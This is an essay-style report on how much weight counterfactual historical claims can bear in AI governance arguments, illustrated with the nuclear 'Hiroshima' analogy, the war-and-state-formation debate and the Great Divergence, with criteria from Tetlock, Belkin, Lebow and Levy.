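# How much weight counterfactual claims about history can bear in arguments about AI governance

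## What a counterfactual claim about history says and how it can be tested

A counterfactual claim about history is a claim about what would have happened if some past condition had been different. Two examples are "without slavery there would have been no American Civil War" and "if Al Gore had won the presidency in 2000, the United States would not have invaded Iraq in 2003". In the second example, the changed condition (a Gore victory) is the antecedent, and the supposed result (no invasion) is the consequent. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, traces such claims back to Herodotus, who argued that Persia would have conquered Greece if Athens had not won the battle of Salamis. Nobody can observe the world in which Athens lost, so philosophers, political scientists and economists have tried to work out how to tell good counterfactual claims from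 bad ones. Some historians have thought the exercise worthless.

The problem matters for AI because much of the thinking about how to govern it starts from earlier technologies. RAND, the American research organisation, notes that people already use comparisons between AI and other things to justify proposals for governing it. Nuclear weapons are the most prominent comparison. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that explicitly draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. Such lessons often depend on a counterfactual claim, because someone who recommends a policy on the grounds that it worked last time is assuming that things would have gone worse without it.

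### An argument from Hiroshima

In July 2026 Yvette Cooper, then the British foreign secretary, published an essay with the think tank Chatham House, *Britain's place in the new world order* (2026). In the passage on AI quoted in The Next Web's *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' and calls for global rules* (2026), she argues roughly that on nuclear weapons, "international agreement came only after the world saw the terrifying power" of the bomb at Hiroshima, and that governments cannot risk waiting for the AI equivalent, so they should agree on rules now.

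The antecedent is that the world does not see the bomb's power at Hiroshima, and the consequent is that no international nuclear agreement follows. The claim also needs what philosophers call a connecting principle to join the two. In the fuller quotation in GMX's *Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper warns AI poses 'Hiroshima' threat without global rules*, Cooper adds that the world then asked what would happen if the technology "fell into the wrong hands". So the principle is roughly that governments accept limits on a dangerous technology once they have seen what it does and imagined somebody else holding it.

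If the principle is strictly true, and governments never accept limits until they have watched a catastrophe, then they will not accept limits on AI before one either, and Cooper's appeal is hopeless. Her conclusion needs a weaker premise, that governments tend to wait but could do otherwise. "Came only after" is compatible with both premises, but it could also merely report the order of events. That order is not very informative here because the bomb, unlike AI, was secret until August 1945. Hiroshima revealed the technology as well as its horror, so a public agreement could hardly have come first.

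The antecedent is imprecise too. In June 1945 a group of Manhattan Project scientists under James Franck urged the American government to demonstrate the bomb on uninhabited land before using it on a city. Had the government agreed, the world might have seen the bomb's terrifying power without the deaths. Asking whether a demonstration would have produced the same agreements is more useful for AI than asking whether they would have come with no bomb at all, because it separates the effect of evidence from the effect of disaster. The forum post *AI Hiroshima (Does A Vivid Example Of Destruction Forestall Apocalypse?)* defines its antecedent more carefully, as a Second World War that ends some other way, with no nuclear bomb ever used in war. But its consequent is also different (a Cold War more likely to become open war), and its author admits to not having researched the topic extensively.

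### Necessity, sufficiency, timing, inevitability

A necessity claim has the form "without X, no Y". Read strictly, Cooper's sentence is a necessity claim. Levy points out that, within a single case, counterfactual analysis is the only way to assess such a claim with evidence, because "without X" describes something that did not happen.

A sufficiency claim has the form "X was enough for Y", and it leaves open what would have happened without X, since something else might also have produced Y. Hiroshima was not enough for nuclear agreement. The Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear activity under an international body, failed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which partly succeeded, dates from 1968. Hatz reports the view of Boudreaux and colleagues that this treaty became possible only once the superpowers were mutually vulnerable. This second necessity claim about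 the same history suggests that a multilateral agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability would mean, which is rather different from Cooper's advice. Both claims may be true, because an outcome can have any number of necessary conditions. For the same reason, showing that X was necessary, as uranium was here, does not show that X was the important cause.

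Timing claims concern when something would have happened, not whether it would have. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, observes that uninventing nuclear weapons would require rewriting a century of science and politics, but small, believable changes might have changed when they arrived.

An inevitability claim is a claim that Y would have happened under any realistic change of conditions. A well-known example comes from McGeorge Bundy, the American national security adviser during the escalation in Vietnam. Many people regard the Vietcong attack on the base at Pleiku in 1965 as an important cause of that escalation. Bundy replied that "Pleikus are like streetcars," meaning that if this attack had not happened, a similar one would soon have led to the same result.

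| Kind of claim | Form | Example | What would defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Necessity | Without X, no Y | Without slavery, no American Civil War | A realistic path to Y that does not go through X |
| Sufficiency | X is enough for Y | A Spanish army ashore in 1588 would have conquered England | A realistic path on which X happens and Y does not |
| Timing | X moved the date of Y | Small changes could have brought the atomic bomb earlier or later | Evidence that Y would have come at about the same date anyway |
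| Inevitability | Y under any realistic change | War in Vietnam would have escalated without Pleiku | One realistic change that prevents Y |

People confuse claims about whether something would have happened with claims about when. A technology can be inevitable in the long run and still arrive ten years later because somebody held back. The inevitability claim "a rival would have built it anyway" therefore doesn't show that restraint is pointless, though listeners often take it that way. Whether the delay is worth having is a separate argument. People make the reverse mistake when they show that an event hastened an agreement and then speak as though there would have been no agreement without it.

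### Six criteria

Tetlock and Belkin's *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996) was the first work to turn scattered advice about counterfactuals into a systematic set of six rules.

The first is clarity about the antecedent, the consequent and the path between them. Levy uses the murder of the Austrian archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914 to show how vague a simple "if" can be. The archduke could have survived because the assassin missed altogether, because he missed and killed the archduke's wife, or because nobody made an attempt, and Austria-Hungary would have reacted differently in each case. "No war" is just as vague, since it could mean no war between Austria and Serbia or no world war, either that summer or for several years. But every added detail makes the imagined world less probable, so more detail is not always better.

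Cotenability is the requirement that the changed condition be compatible with everything else the argument assumes. One claim that may fail it is that if Richard Nixon had won the very close election of 1960, he would have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. This sounds reasonable because Nixon was more hawkish than Kennedy. But as Lebow points out, a more hawkish president would probably also have sent American forces to rescue the failing Bay of Pigs invasion in April 1961. If they had overthrown Castro, there would have been no communist Cuba to put missiles in, so the same hawkishness that makes the bombing believable would have prevented the missile crisis.

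The third rule is the minimal rewrite, which says that an alternative history should change as few known facts as possible. The archduke's survival qualifies easily, because the procession's wrong turn led his car to stop in front of the assassin. A Gore victory in 2000 also qualifies, since changing a few ballots in Florida would have been enough. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 does not, because whatever had made the country democratic would have changed a great deal else. The claim that it would have prevented the Cold War is therefore close to untestable. The rule restricts only the initial change, whose consequences may be as large as the evidence allows.

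The fourth and fifth criteria, fit with well-established theory and fit with well-established statistics, concern the connecting principle. We can't observe what would have happened, so only general knowledge of how things work can rule out one continuation in favour of another. This works best in sport. Analysts of American football have records of enough games to estimate each side's chance of winning from any point in a match, so they can answer "what if they had kicked?" fairly reliably. No comparable estimates exist for presidents deciding whether to go to war. Levy would therefore relax the fifth criterion to require only consistency with the empirical evidence in general, including case studies and documents that record what leaders intended.

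The last criterion is that the principle must have implications that can be tested against real cases. An explanation that is built for a single case and predicts nothing about any other could justify any consequent. Research could make Cooper's argument much stronger or much weaker here. If governments limit dangerous technologies only after seeing the damage, then agreements on other technologies should also have come after visible damage.

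Levy's further requirements include proximity in time, because a long chain of events offers many places for something unforeseen to intervene. Another is attention to second-order counterfactuals, which are later developments in the alternative history that return events to the course they actually took. Levy illustrates this with Lebow's argument that if the archduke had lived, the growth of Russian power would have forced Germany by 1917 to give up its plan for a quick offensive in the west, reducing the danger of a general war. Levy finds this picture of 1917 quite plausible, but he objects that German leaders would have found it plausible too, giving them a strong reason to start a war before it came true.

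### Lebow's objection

Lebow thinks several of these criteria are too strict for the subject. He argues that international relations has no established laws, so requiring consistency with them is either meaningless or encourages people to use whatever theory they already believe. Statistics are not much more reliable. He and Janice Gross Stein examined the data sets that scholars had used to test deterrence and found that ideology had influenced which cases were chosen and which were counted as Western successes.

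He also noticed that the criteria conflict. Most theories in the field are about large structures, such as the form of a state's government or the distribution of power among states, which a minimal rewrite can't alter. It can alter small events such as an illness, a missed message or a wrong turn, but no theory of politics covers those. A claim that does well on the third criterion will therefore tend to do badly on the fourth.

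His solution is to separate two uses of counterfactuals. Plausible-world counterfactuals start from a change that could have happened and must lead to the result by believable steps. Miracle counterfactuals don't have to meet these conditions. One of his examples, taken from Tetlock and Belkin, is that NATO would not have allowed the slaughter of Bosnians if Bosnians had been blue-nosed dolphins. The premise is impossible, but the claim is still a pointed remark about whose suffering moves Western governments. John Mueller's argument that the superpowers would have kept the peace without nuclear weapons is also a miracle counterfactual on this definition. We can learn something about deterrence from it even though the world it describes could never have existed.

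Lebow offers eight criteria of his own for plausible worlds. He keeps clarity, cotenability and the minimal rewrite, but instead of fit with theory he requires only a statement of the theories and findings being relied on. The other four are that whatever brings about the antecedent must not undermine it, that a long chain of steps is improbable, that changing one thing changes others, and that second-order counterfactuals may undo the result. In his deliberately absurd example of a long chain, if Mozart had lived to sixty-five he might have founded a style that held romanticism in check, which might have tempered nationalism, which might have prevented both world war and the Holocaust. If each of five steps has an even chance, the whole chain has a probability of about 0.03.

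Lebow acknowledges that his list can weed out poor counterfactuals but cannot validate good ones. That seems right for his main purpose, which is to make scholars less sure that things had to turn out as they did. But policy arguments use counterfactuals as evidence, and Lebow himself holds that methods should suit the use. Someone who uses a counterfactual to argue for a treaty therefore has to meet something closer to the strict standard, or else admit that the history is there to provoke thought.

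### Whether counterfactuals belong in history at all

E. H. Carr, the historian of Soviet Russia, called counterfactuals parlour games. Levy divides Carr's complaint into three charges: the choice of turning point is arbitrary, the account of what followed is speculative, and the result supports what the writer already wanted to believe. E. P. Thompson, the historian of the English working class, dismissed the genre in *The Poverty of Theory* as "unhistorical shit". Richard Evans, a historian of modern Germany, wrote a 2013 book on the subject and found wishful thinking throughout the genre.

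Evans has many examples to draw on. Niall Ferguson, who has done more than anyone to popularise counterfactual history, suggested that if Britain had stayed out of the war in 1914, even for some weeks, continental Europe might have become something like today's European Union. Lebow objects that Germany would have had to defeat France and then Russia, organise the continent so that other nations benefited, make no further demands, and become a liberal country, and that Ferguson gives no reasons to expect any of this. Lebow also cites a survey of international relations specialists in which those most attached to general theories were the most dismissive of plausible-world counterfactuals, yet also the most likely to use second-order ones to argue that history would have returned to its actual course.

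The economic historian Robert Fogel, who estimated how the American economy would have grown without railways, and the political scientist James Fearon give the standard reply that every causal claim already contains a counterfactual one. Saying that X caused Y implies that without X, other things being equal, Y would not have happened or would have been less likely. People who argue about which of several causes mattered most are therefore arguing about which of several imaginary worlds is most believable. Carr himself wrote that the study of history is a study of causes. He also held that Stalin had hijacked the Bolshevik Revolution, which makes little sense unless socialism would have developed differently without Stalin.

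I don't think the critics have a good answer to this, but it establishes less than its defenders sometimes suppose.

It shows that historians cannot avoid counterfactuals, but not that any particular one is reliable. Carr's three charges still fairly describe how counterfactual history goes wrong, and they apply equally to ordinary causal history, where the counterfactual is unstated and so harder to check. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known, makes unstated counterfactuals even more tempting.

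### The probability of necessity

Evidence rarely justifies more than a degree of confidence in a claim of the form "without X, no Y." The probability of necessity is the chance that Y would not have occurred without X, given that both occurred. The computer scientist Judea Pearl named this quantity, and he and Jin Tian worked out how precisely data can determine it.

Write P(y|x) for the share of cases with X in which Y occurs, and P(y|not x) for the share of cases without X in which Y occurs. Suppose also that X is as good as randomly assigned, meaning that the cases with X do not differ systematically from the cases without it in any other way that affects Y. Then the probability of necessity is

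at least [P(y|x) − P(y|not x)] / P(y|x), and

at most P(not y|not x) / P(y|x),

with both figures kept between 0 and 1.

If P(y|x) = 0.6 and P(y|not x) = 0.3, the probability of necessity is at least (0.6 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.5. The formula for the upper limit gives 0.7 / 0.6, which is more than 1, so the upper limit is 1.

Even perfect data leave so wide a range because nobody can observe the same case both with X and without it. Suppose that, out of 100 cases, Y would occur in 60 with X and in 30 without it. If all 30 are among the 60, Y would have happened anyway in half of the 60, so the probability that X was necessary is 0.5. If the two groups do not overlap, X was necessary in all 60 and would have prevented Y in the other 30, so the probability is 1. No experiment can distinguish these possibilities by counting outcomes, because both produce the same counts.

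If X never prevents Y, the lower figure is exact. That assumption is not safe for disasters and agreements, because a frightening event can push governments towards secrecy and an arms race as well as towards a treaty. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe list excessive secrecy and the emerging Cold War among the reasons why support for international control of atomic energy eroded after 1945.

The upper limit sometimes matters more. If P(y|x) = 0.9 and P(y|not x) = 0.6, the range runs from 0.33 to 0.44. Although Y nearly always follows X here, X was probably not necessary in any given case, because Y is common without X.

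History rarely comes close to meeting the condition about random assignment. Assassination attempts are one of the few cases that do. Levy describes work by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, who argued that whether an attempt on a leader's life succeeds is largely luck, and compared successes with failures to measure leaders' effect on war and political institutions. Disasters are further from random, because heavy traffic on a shipping route causes more collisions and would also give the route's users more reason to agree on rules even if there were no collisions. For Hiroshima there is no set of cases to count, so anyone who puts a number on that necessity claim is relying on judgement, and the formula is mainly a reminder of what the number is supposed to mean.

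### Weight

In this report, the weight of a historical claim is how much it should change a reasonable person's confidence in a policy conclusion. Weight depends on more than whether the claim is true.

An argument about AI that starts from the past makes at least three claims: a counterfactual claim about the past case, a claim that the lesson of that case transfers to AI, and a forecast of how AI and its politics will develop. A pessimistic version of the Hiroshima argument might claim that without the sight of a destroyed city there would have been no nuclear agreement for decades, that governments will respond to AI as they did to the bomb, and that nothing short of a disaster will frighten them in time. Someone who gives the first claim a probability of 0.7, the second 0.6 if the first holds, and the third 0.7 if both hold should give all three together a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7,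 or about 0.29.

The 0.29 measures only the support this chain of reasoning gives the conclusion, which may also be true for other reasons. If our reader would still give the conclusion a probability of 0.4 when the chain fails, the total is 0.29 + 0.71 × 0.4, or about 0.58. The argument has raised the reader's probability from 0.4 to 0.58, which is useful but much less than the confident tone of most historical analogies would suggest.

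Better history alone can raise the probability of the whole chain only a little. Even if new archives made the first link certain, the probability would rise only to 0.42, because the transfer and the forecast would be as doubtful as before. The transfer is often the weakest of the three. Hatz collects differences between AI and the bomb from the literature, including that AI is software and hard to monitor, that private companies lead its development whereas states led the bomb's, and that there is no agreement about its risks comparable to the mood after Hiroshima. Hatz still finds the comparison useful because it supplies concepts, warns of what may fail and makes ambitious proposals thinkable. This is a fair point about those uses. American officials seriously proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, and a person can draw courage from that without any counterfactual, but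 it does not raise the probability that a similar proposal would work for AI.

Selection also reduces the weight a historical case can bear. Most people who cite a case went looking for one, and history is large enough to supply cases for opposing views. They can cite Hiroshima to argue that rules follow disasters, or argue that rules can come first by citing the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which banned nuclear weapons from orbit before any state had put one there.

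A likelihood ratio shows how much choosing cases to fit a thesis weakens them as evidence. It is the probability of finding the evidence if the thesis is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the thesis is false. Suppose a determined advocate would find a supporting case 95 times in 100 if the thesis were true, and 90 times in 100 if it were false. The ratio is about 1.06, so a reader who began at 50 per cent should move to 51. Even an accurate case adds little here, because the advocate would very likely have found one like it if the thesis were false. Now suppose a researcher chooses a case before knowing how it turned out, and such a case would support the thesis 60 times in 100 if it were true and 20 times in 100 if it were false. The ratio is 3, and the same reader should move from 50 per cent to 75. A researcher can also avoid the selection problem when the history is already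 well known, by listing every agreement of a certain type and counting how many followed a disaster, provided the rule for including an agreement does not depend on whether it followed one.

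## Whether states needed war to become strong

Social scientists have tested few necessity claims about history as thoroughly as the claim that states needed war to become strong. Its best-known version comes from the American sociologist Charles Tilly, who wrote in 1975 that "war made the state, and the state made war". Scholars call this the bellicist theory of state formation, and *Beyond Colonialism* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) describes it as a tacit consensus across the social sciences and humanities. Researchers have since checked it against states that fought and stayed weak, states that may have grown strong in peace, and lists of European states that include hundreds that no longer exist.

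### How war was supposed to build states

*War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (Tilly, 1985) describes how a lord who wants to hold territory and take more can build a state without intending to. Fighting rivals costs money. Plunder, land sales and the seizure of merchants' property bring in some quickly, but in the long run the lord needs regular taxes and bankers willing to lend. Collecting taxes requires assessors, accountants, courts and police. It also means disarming or buying off local magnates, who have their own soldiers. The larger army and tax office then make the next war possible.

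French royal borrowing grew with war. In 1522, after losing Milan, Francis I borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris at 12.5 per cent. The debt had reached 300 million francs by 1595 and about 3 billion, roughly eighteen years of royal revenue, by the death of Louis XIV in 1715. Taxes also rose in wartime and rarely fell back to their old level afterwards. In Britain they rose from 15 to 24 per cent of national income during the Napoleonic Wars.

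Ordinary people resisted, and where they resisted hard enough, rulers conceded guarantees of rights, representative assemblies and courts of appeal. Tilly compares state-making to a protection racket because governments often created the dangers that they charged their subjects to avoid. But in Europe, the subjects who paid gradually gained some control over their governments.

The last part of the mechanism is elimination. In Tilly's view, a state that put little effort into war before the twentieth century was likely to disappear. War therefore both changed the states that fought and removed some of the others.

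The same military effort produced bureaucracies of different sizes. Prussia built an immense one because it was trying to match larger neighbours from a small population. England and Holland had plenty of trade to tax, so they needed far fewer officials.

Tilly himself warned that his essay presented this argument with "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name".

### Two versions of the claim

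Tilly's phrase "War makes states", from the 1985 essay, is consistent with both a strict claim, that no state would have become strong without war, and a weaker one, that war made some states stronger than they would otherwise have been. A single state that became strong in peace would refute the strict claim but not the weaker one.

"Strong" is vague as well. Some researchers measure it by territory, others by tax revenue or by whether the state survived. A finding about one measure may not hold for the others, because a state can be strong by one and weak by another. Fifteenth-century Venice was tiny and rich, while eighteenth-century Poland was large and could barely raise an army. "War" might mean fighting or only the threat of it. A ruler whose army deterred every attack would support the theory if a threat counts as war, but would be evidence against it if only fighting does.

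### What comparing states can show

Political scientists still use the method of agreement, which John Stuart Mill described in *A System of Logic* (1843). The researcher collects cases in which the result occurred and looks for what they have in common. France, Prussia, Britain and Russia were all powerful by 1800, and all had fought a great deal. A single strong state that had not fought would disprove the claim that war was necessary. But the method cannot show that war contributed to their strength, because weak states may have fought just as often, and in Europe they did. *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (Gennaioli and Voth, 2015) reports that great powers were at war with each other in 95 per cent of the years of the sixteenth century and 94 per cent of those of the seventeenth. The strong states of 1800 were also all Christian, but that does not show that Christianity made them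 strong, because Poland was Christian too and was weak.

The method of difference requires two cases that are alike in everything except the suspected cause. If two countries differed only in that one fought wars, and only that one became strong, war made the difference. No two countries are that similar, which is why Mill himself thought the method hopeless for politics. Rulers also choose their wars, so a state may fight because it is already strong, and the comparison would then mistake the effect for the cause.

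Starting from the states that still exist makes the problem worse. Suppose a continent begins with 100 states, 60 that fight heavily and 40 that hardly fight.

| History | States at the start | Became strong | Strong and still on the map 300 years later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fought heavily | 60 | 18 | 15 |
| Hardly fought | 40 | 12 | 0 |

In each row, 30 per cent of the states became strong, so fighting made no difference to a state's chances, and twelve states became strong without it. On these figures the lower limit on the probability of necessity is zero. A historian who works back from the later map finds fifteen strong states, all with a long record of war, and concludes that war was necessary. That historian also overlooks the 42 states that fought heavily and stayed weak.

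How far the table supports Tilly depends on how the twelve peaceful states disappeared. If their neighbours conquered them, it supports him on elimination, since a state could become strong without war but could not last without it. If they disappeared through royal marriages and voluntary unions, the table doesn't support him even on elimination.

### Counting the small states

Scott Abramson's *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016) uses a nearly complete list of European states from 1100 to 1790, including minor German counties. To be included, a territory had to be free of foreign military occupation, have the power to tax, and not share its ruler with another territory on the list.

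The average state grew from about 33,000 square kilometres in 1400 to 71,000 in 1790, as the bellicist theory predicts, but a few very large states account for the increase. The median state shrank from about 15,000 square kilometres in 1100 to about 300 in 1790. Large states were also more likely to disappear than small ones. Among states that had already lasted a century, one at the 75th percentile of size was roughly a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the 25th. This relationship did not change during the centuries when armies became much larger and more expensive.

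Abramson attributes the survival of small states to their wealth. Before mass conscription, a rich city could hire its soldiers, and Venice's revenue in the fifteenth century was 60 per cent greater than France's. On this account, the supposed effects of war appear only in the relatively small set of cases from which scholars built the theory.

The median is an odd measure here, though, because it counts a German abbey and the kingdom of France equally. Measured by land, Europe did consolidate. The chance that two randomly chosen points lay in the same state rose from 0.09 in 1490 to 0.23 in 1790. Mainly small states disappeared in wartime, and mainly larger ones in peacetime. Over those three centuries Prussia grew mostly through war, although France gained slightly more land peacefully than by fighting. Abramson's evidence is therefore strong against the idea that a state had to become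 large to survive, but much weaker against the idea that the large states grew through war. It is not really about strength, if strength means the ability to tax and administer.

Abramson's own explanation is that towns kept Europe divided. The evidence comes from a natural experiment, in which something nobody controls, such as the weather, distributes a cause roughly at random. Areas where temperatures happened to suit wheat and other cereals could support more people, and so more towns. Abramson uses this chance variation to separate the effect of towns on states from the effect of states on towns, and finds that towns led to small independent states. The method works only if the weather affected the political map through towns and in no other way. That is debatable, since good harvests also help a lord feed soldiers and raise revenue. And because nothing comparable distributed wars at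 random, the experiment supports a rival to Tilly's explanation without directly testing Tilly's.

### When war raised revenue

Europeans fought constantly in the Middle Ages without building modern states, and Gennaioli and Voth set out to explain why war should have started to work after 1500. (They also give China's Warring States period as an example of frequent war without capable states. Many historians would object, because Qin, the kingdom that won, is a standard example of a bureaucracy built for war.)

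Their model has two rulers who each decide whether to centralise taxation. Centralising brings in more revenue later but costs money now, because the ruler has to buy off or defeat local princes. If war comes, the winner takes revenue from the loser. Suppose first that money does little to win battles. The richer ruler is then about as likely to lose as the poorer one but has more revenue to lose, which gives the poorer ruler good reason to attack. Centralising mainly increases what a ruler could lose in a war, so the threat of war leads to less state-building than there would be in a peaceful world.

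Now suppose that the side with more money usually wins wars. Cannon could knock down medieval walls, and both standing armies and the new fortresses that could withstand cannon were very expensive. A ruler of a united country then gains by centralising. A ruler of a divided country, who would have to overcome many local powers first, expects to lose anyway and so does not try to centralise.

Gennaioli and Voth tested this against 374 battles and the tax records of the main European powers. As money became more important to victory, states that were more united pulled ahead, while some divided ones collected less tax than before. Between 1500 and the 1780s, the tax burden per person, measured against urban wages, rose from 1.5 to 15.5 in England and fell from 1.7 to 1.5 in the Ottoman Empire. Poland's revenue was half of England's in 1500 and a twentieth of it in 1780. By 1795 its neighbours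 had divided up the whole country. All of these states were often at war, so war was not enough to make a state strong, and in some places it seems to have done harm.

Recent work adds further conditions. Cox, Dincecco and Onorato (2025), in *Warfare, Fiscal Gridlock, and State Formation During Europe's Military Revolution*, find that war pushed states into lasting reform where the powers to tax and to spend were divided between ruler and parliament. The two had been blocking each other, and the pressure of war ended the deadlock in favour of one or the other. Where the ruler already held both powers, war did not bring the same reforms. Goldstein and Magiya (2026), in *How Much War Builds a State?*, find that low to moderate pressure from war strengthened the state against its elites, but too much weakened it. A government that started with little control over its revenue could fall into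 what they call a capacity trap, giving up future income to pay for the war it was already fighting. They support this with European revenue data and the histories of France and the Ottoman Empire.

### War and weak states outside Europe

Latin America seems to have fought wars without building strong states. Miguel Centeno argued in *Blood and Debt* (2002) that its wars were too limited to build states, and that governments paid for them with foreign loans and customs duties. They never had to tax their own landowners, so they came out of the wars in debt and without a system for collecting taxes. Jeffrey Herbst, in *States and Power in Africa* (2000), explained Africa's weak states partly by geography. *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* summarises his reasoning that where land is plentiful and people are few, a ruler may lose less by giving up some land than by fighting to keep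 it. Hui, in *How Tilly's State Formation Paradigm is Revolutionizing the Study of Chinese Statemaking*, quotes Nic Cheeseman's similar judgement that "the development of states in Africa has had little to do with war".

Centeno's cases count against the idea that war is enough to make a state strong. Herbst's are at least consistent with the idea that war is necessary, since African states were weak and fought few wars of conquest against each other. But this is the method of difference applied to whole continents, and Africa differed from Europe in much more than the number of its wars. Most African states had inherited their borders and administrations from colonial powers only a few decades before Herbst was writing.

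Luis Schenoni thinks Centeno's argument fits the twentieth century but not the nineteenth. Broadstreet's *How War Made the State* reports his reply that Latin America was the most peaceful region in the twentieth century, but that its nineteenth-century wars were long and killed many people relative to the size of the populations. The region's last major war, between Bolivia and Paraguay, ended in 1935. Schenoni (2020), in *Bringing War Back in*, argues that scholars have concentrated on preparation for war and the elimination of weak states, and have overlooked who won. A government that wins can keep the army and taxes it created for the war, but defeat discredits them, and the opponents who take over dismantle them.

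To test this, Schenoni applies a method called difference-in-differences to Latin American countries between 1865 and 1913. He measures how much state capacity changed among the winners of wars and subtracts the change among the losers. This removes the effect of anything that raised both groups equally, such as a boom in world trade. The method assumes that winners and losers would have developed in parallel if the wars had ended differently, which is doubtful if the winners were already improving faster and won for that reason. Schenoni also studies two wars in detail, the Paraguayan War of 1864–70 and the War of the Pacific of 1879–83, in which Chile defeated Peru and Bolivia.

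Latin America is a good place to look for this effect because its defeated states usually survived, whereas many of Europe's losers disappeared and can't be compared with the winners. Comparing winners with losers can show that the result of a war mattered, but because both had fought, it can't show whether either would have done as well in peace. In *Victory, Institutions, and State Formation in Latin America*, Gachet and Baquero-Mendez (2026) studied the same period and found that the effects of winning and losing varied with the institutions that countries had inherited from colonial rule.

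### Looking for a strong state without war

Anna Grzymala-Busse, a political scientist at Stanford, offers the most developed alternative to the war explanation for Europe. In *Sacred Foundations*, she argues that the medieval Catholic Church, then the richest and best-organised political body on the continent, provided models for administration, law and parliaments. Kings copied its offices and procedures, often while quarrelling with it. According to a review in *Reading Religion*, she concludes that war was neither necessary nor sufficient for states to become strong.

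Grzymala-Busse (2023), in *Tilly Goes to Church*, also challenges the starting point of the bellicist account, which holds that the collapse of empires left Europe fragmented and that war then joined the pieces together. Using data on papal conflicts and religious institutions, she finds that fragmentation was closely associated with conflict involving the papacy and followed from deliberate choices. The popes' main opponents were the Holy Roman Emperors, who ruled Germany and claimed northern Italy. Abramson credits the towns in much the same region, so some of the same evidence could support either explanation.

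She is blunter in a 2023 Democracy Paradox interview, *Anna Grzymala-Busse on the Sacred Foundations of Modern Politics*, where she says that war creates the need for a state but destroys the capacity to build one. She gives Ukraine as a current example.

Her evidence seriously challenges the view that European institutions began with the gunpowder wars. It challenges the strict necessity claim less, because the kings who copied the Church were fighting each other at the time, and the popes' own conflicts were often wars. Dufouleur (2023), in *The ecclesiastic roots of the modern state*, sees the argument as a revival of an old one and thinks it faces several obstacles.

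Korea and Japan come closer to being the missing case. Chin-Hao Huang and David Kang's *State Formation in Korea and Japan, 400–800 CE* (2021) dates centralised states there to between the fifth and ninth centuries, a thousand years before Europe's. Huang and Kang argue that these states formed because Korean and Japanese rulers admired Chinese government and copied it. In *The Absence of Bellicist Pressures in State Formation, 400–800 CE* (2022), they count only one war involving Korea, Japan and China between the fourth and eighth centuries, the war of 660–668 that unified much of Korea. China was divided during the first part of this period and threatened nobody.

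If this is right, the strict claim is false. But the count depends on what qualifies as a war. The three Korean kingdoms fought one another repeatedly, and China's Sui dynasty invaded the northernmost of them several times between 598 and 614. Japan faced less danger, but after losing a major battle off the Korean coast in 663, it built fortresses against a possible invasion and carried out a national census in 670. A defender of Tilly could say that fear of war sped up Japan's reforms. But Japan's rulers had begun copying Chinese institutions well before the defeat, so fear may explain the timing of the reforms better than the institutions themselves.

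### The defence of Tilly

A post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva argues that Tilly's approach cannot support the formula "more war, more state". In his later book, *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), Tilly asked why Europe had produced so many different kinds of state. Part of his answer was that rulers with rich cities could hire soldiers, while rulers without them had to take men and food from the countryside by force. On this reading, the long survival of Venice is consistent with his theory. So is the ruin of Poland, because the theory holds that war eliminates some states.

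This is fair to Tilly, but it gives up much of what made the slogan attractive. If war may enlarge a state, destroy it or leave it small and rich, the theory offers little guidance until somebody works out when to expect each result. The studies of money, unity, political institutions and victory have started to do that, and they make a fairly convincing case for the weaker claim that war strengthened some states under particular conditions. There is much less evidence for the strict claim that states needed war to become strong. Korea and Japan are probably counterexamples, and Europe doesn't offer a clean test because no major European power spent these centuries at peace.

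How much war itself contributed to making states strong is also uncertain. Tilly thought that rulers and subjects had constrained one another through long struggles over taxes and soldiers. Many states that became independent in the twentieth century instead received weapons and military training from foreign patrons, which he blamed for armies that overshadowed every other institution. Centeno's Latin American governments avoided the same struggles by borrowing abroad. In both cases rulers had soldiers without having to bargain with taxpayers. If the bargaining built the institutions, some other expense might have served as well as war, provided it was as large and rulers could meet it only by asking their subjects for money. European history before 1800 offers little chance to test this, because military costs regularly made up 80 per cent or more of government spending, as Gennaioli and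 Voth note.

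## Whether Europe needed rival states to grow rich

In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, north-western Europe became much richer and more powerful than China or any other part of the world. Historians call this the Great Divergence. One explanation, which goes back to Montesquieu and David Hume, is that Europe consisted of many competing states while a single emperor usually ruled China. This explanation covers trade, science and the freedom to leave one state for another, as well as the wars that supposedly strengthened European states.

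Walter Scheidel, a historian of ancient Rome at Stanford, argues that Europe did need rival states to grow rich. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), he says that nothing like the Roman Empire ever returned to Europe, and that the absence of such an empire was "the single most important precondition" for modern economic growth. He also calls this absence indispensable, which makes his argument a necessity claim. Ranking it above every other precondition is a further claim and would need its own evidence.

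### How rivalry was supposed to help

In *The European Miracle* (1981), the economic historian E. L. Jones argued that competition between states restrained rulers, because merchants and craftsmen could take their money and skills to a neighbour. Joel Mokyr, another economic historian, applies the same reasoning to ideas. In Koyama's summary (*Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, 2021), unorthodox thinkers could flee persecution, and conservatives in different countries never managed to work together to suppress new ideas. Mokyr adds that educated Europeans shared a culture, so a scholar in exile could still take part in the same debates. The Qing emperors, by contrast, could persecute scholars throughout China.

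Philip Hoffman emphasises military pressure. He treats early modern Europe as a tournament in which rulers spent heavily on gunpowder weapons to win the prize, and the weapons improved as a result.

The third mechanism is that no single ruler could stop a technology everywhere in Europe. In the early fifteenth century China's Ming dynasty sent fleets across the Indian Ocean at enormous expense, then ended the voyages when opinion at court changed. Scheidel calls this "a textbook case of monopolistic decision making". Columbus failed to persuade the king of Portugal but then got his ships from Castile.

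Koyama cites Tonio Andrade's finding that China, too, was often divided and often at war before 1683, so military competition alone cannot distinguish Europe from China until quite late.

### Could an empire have come back?

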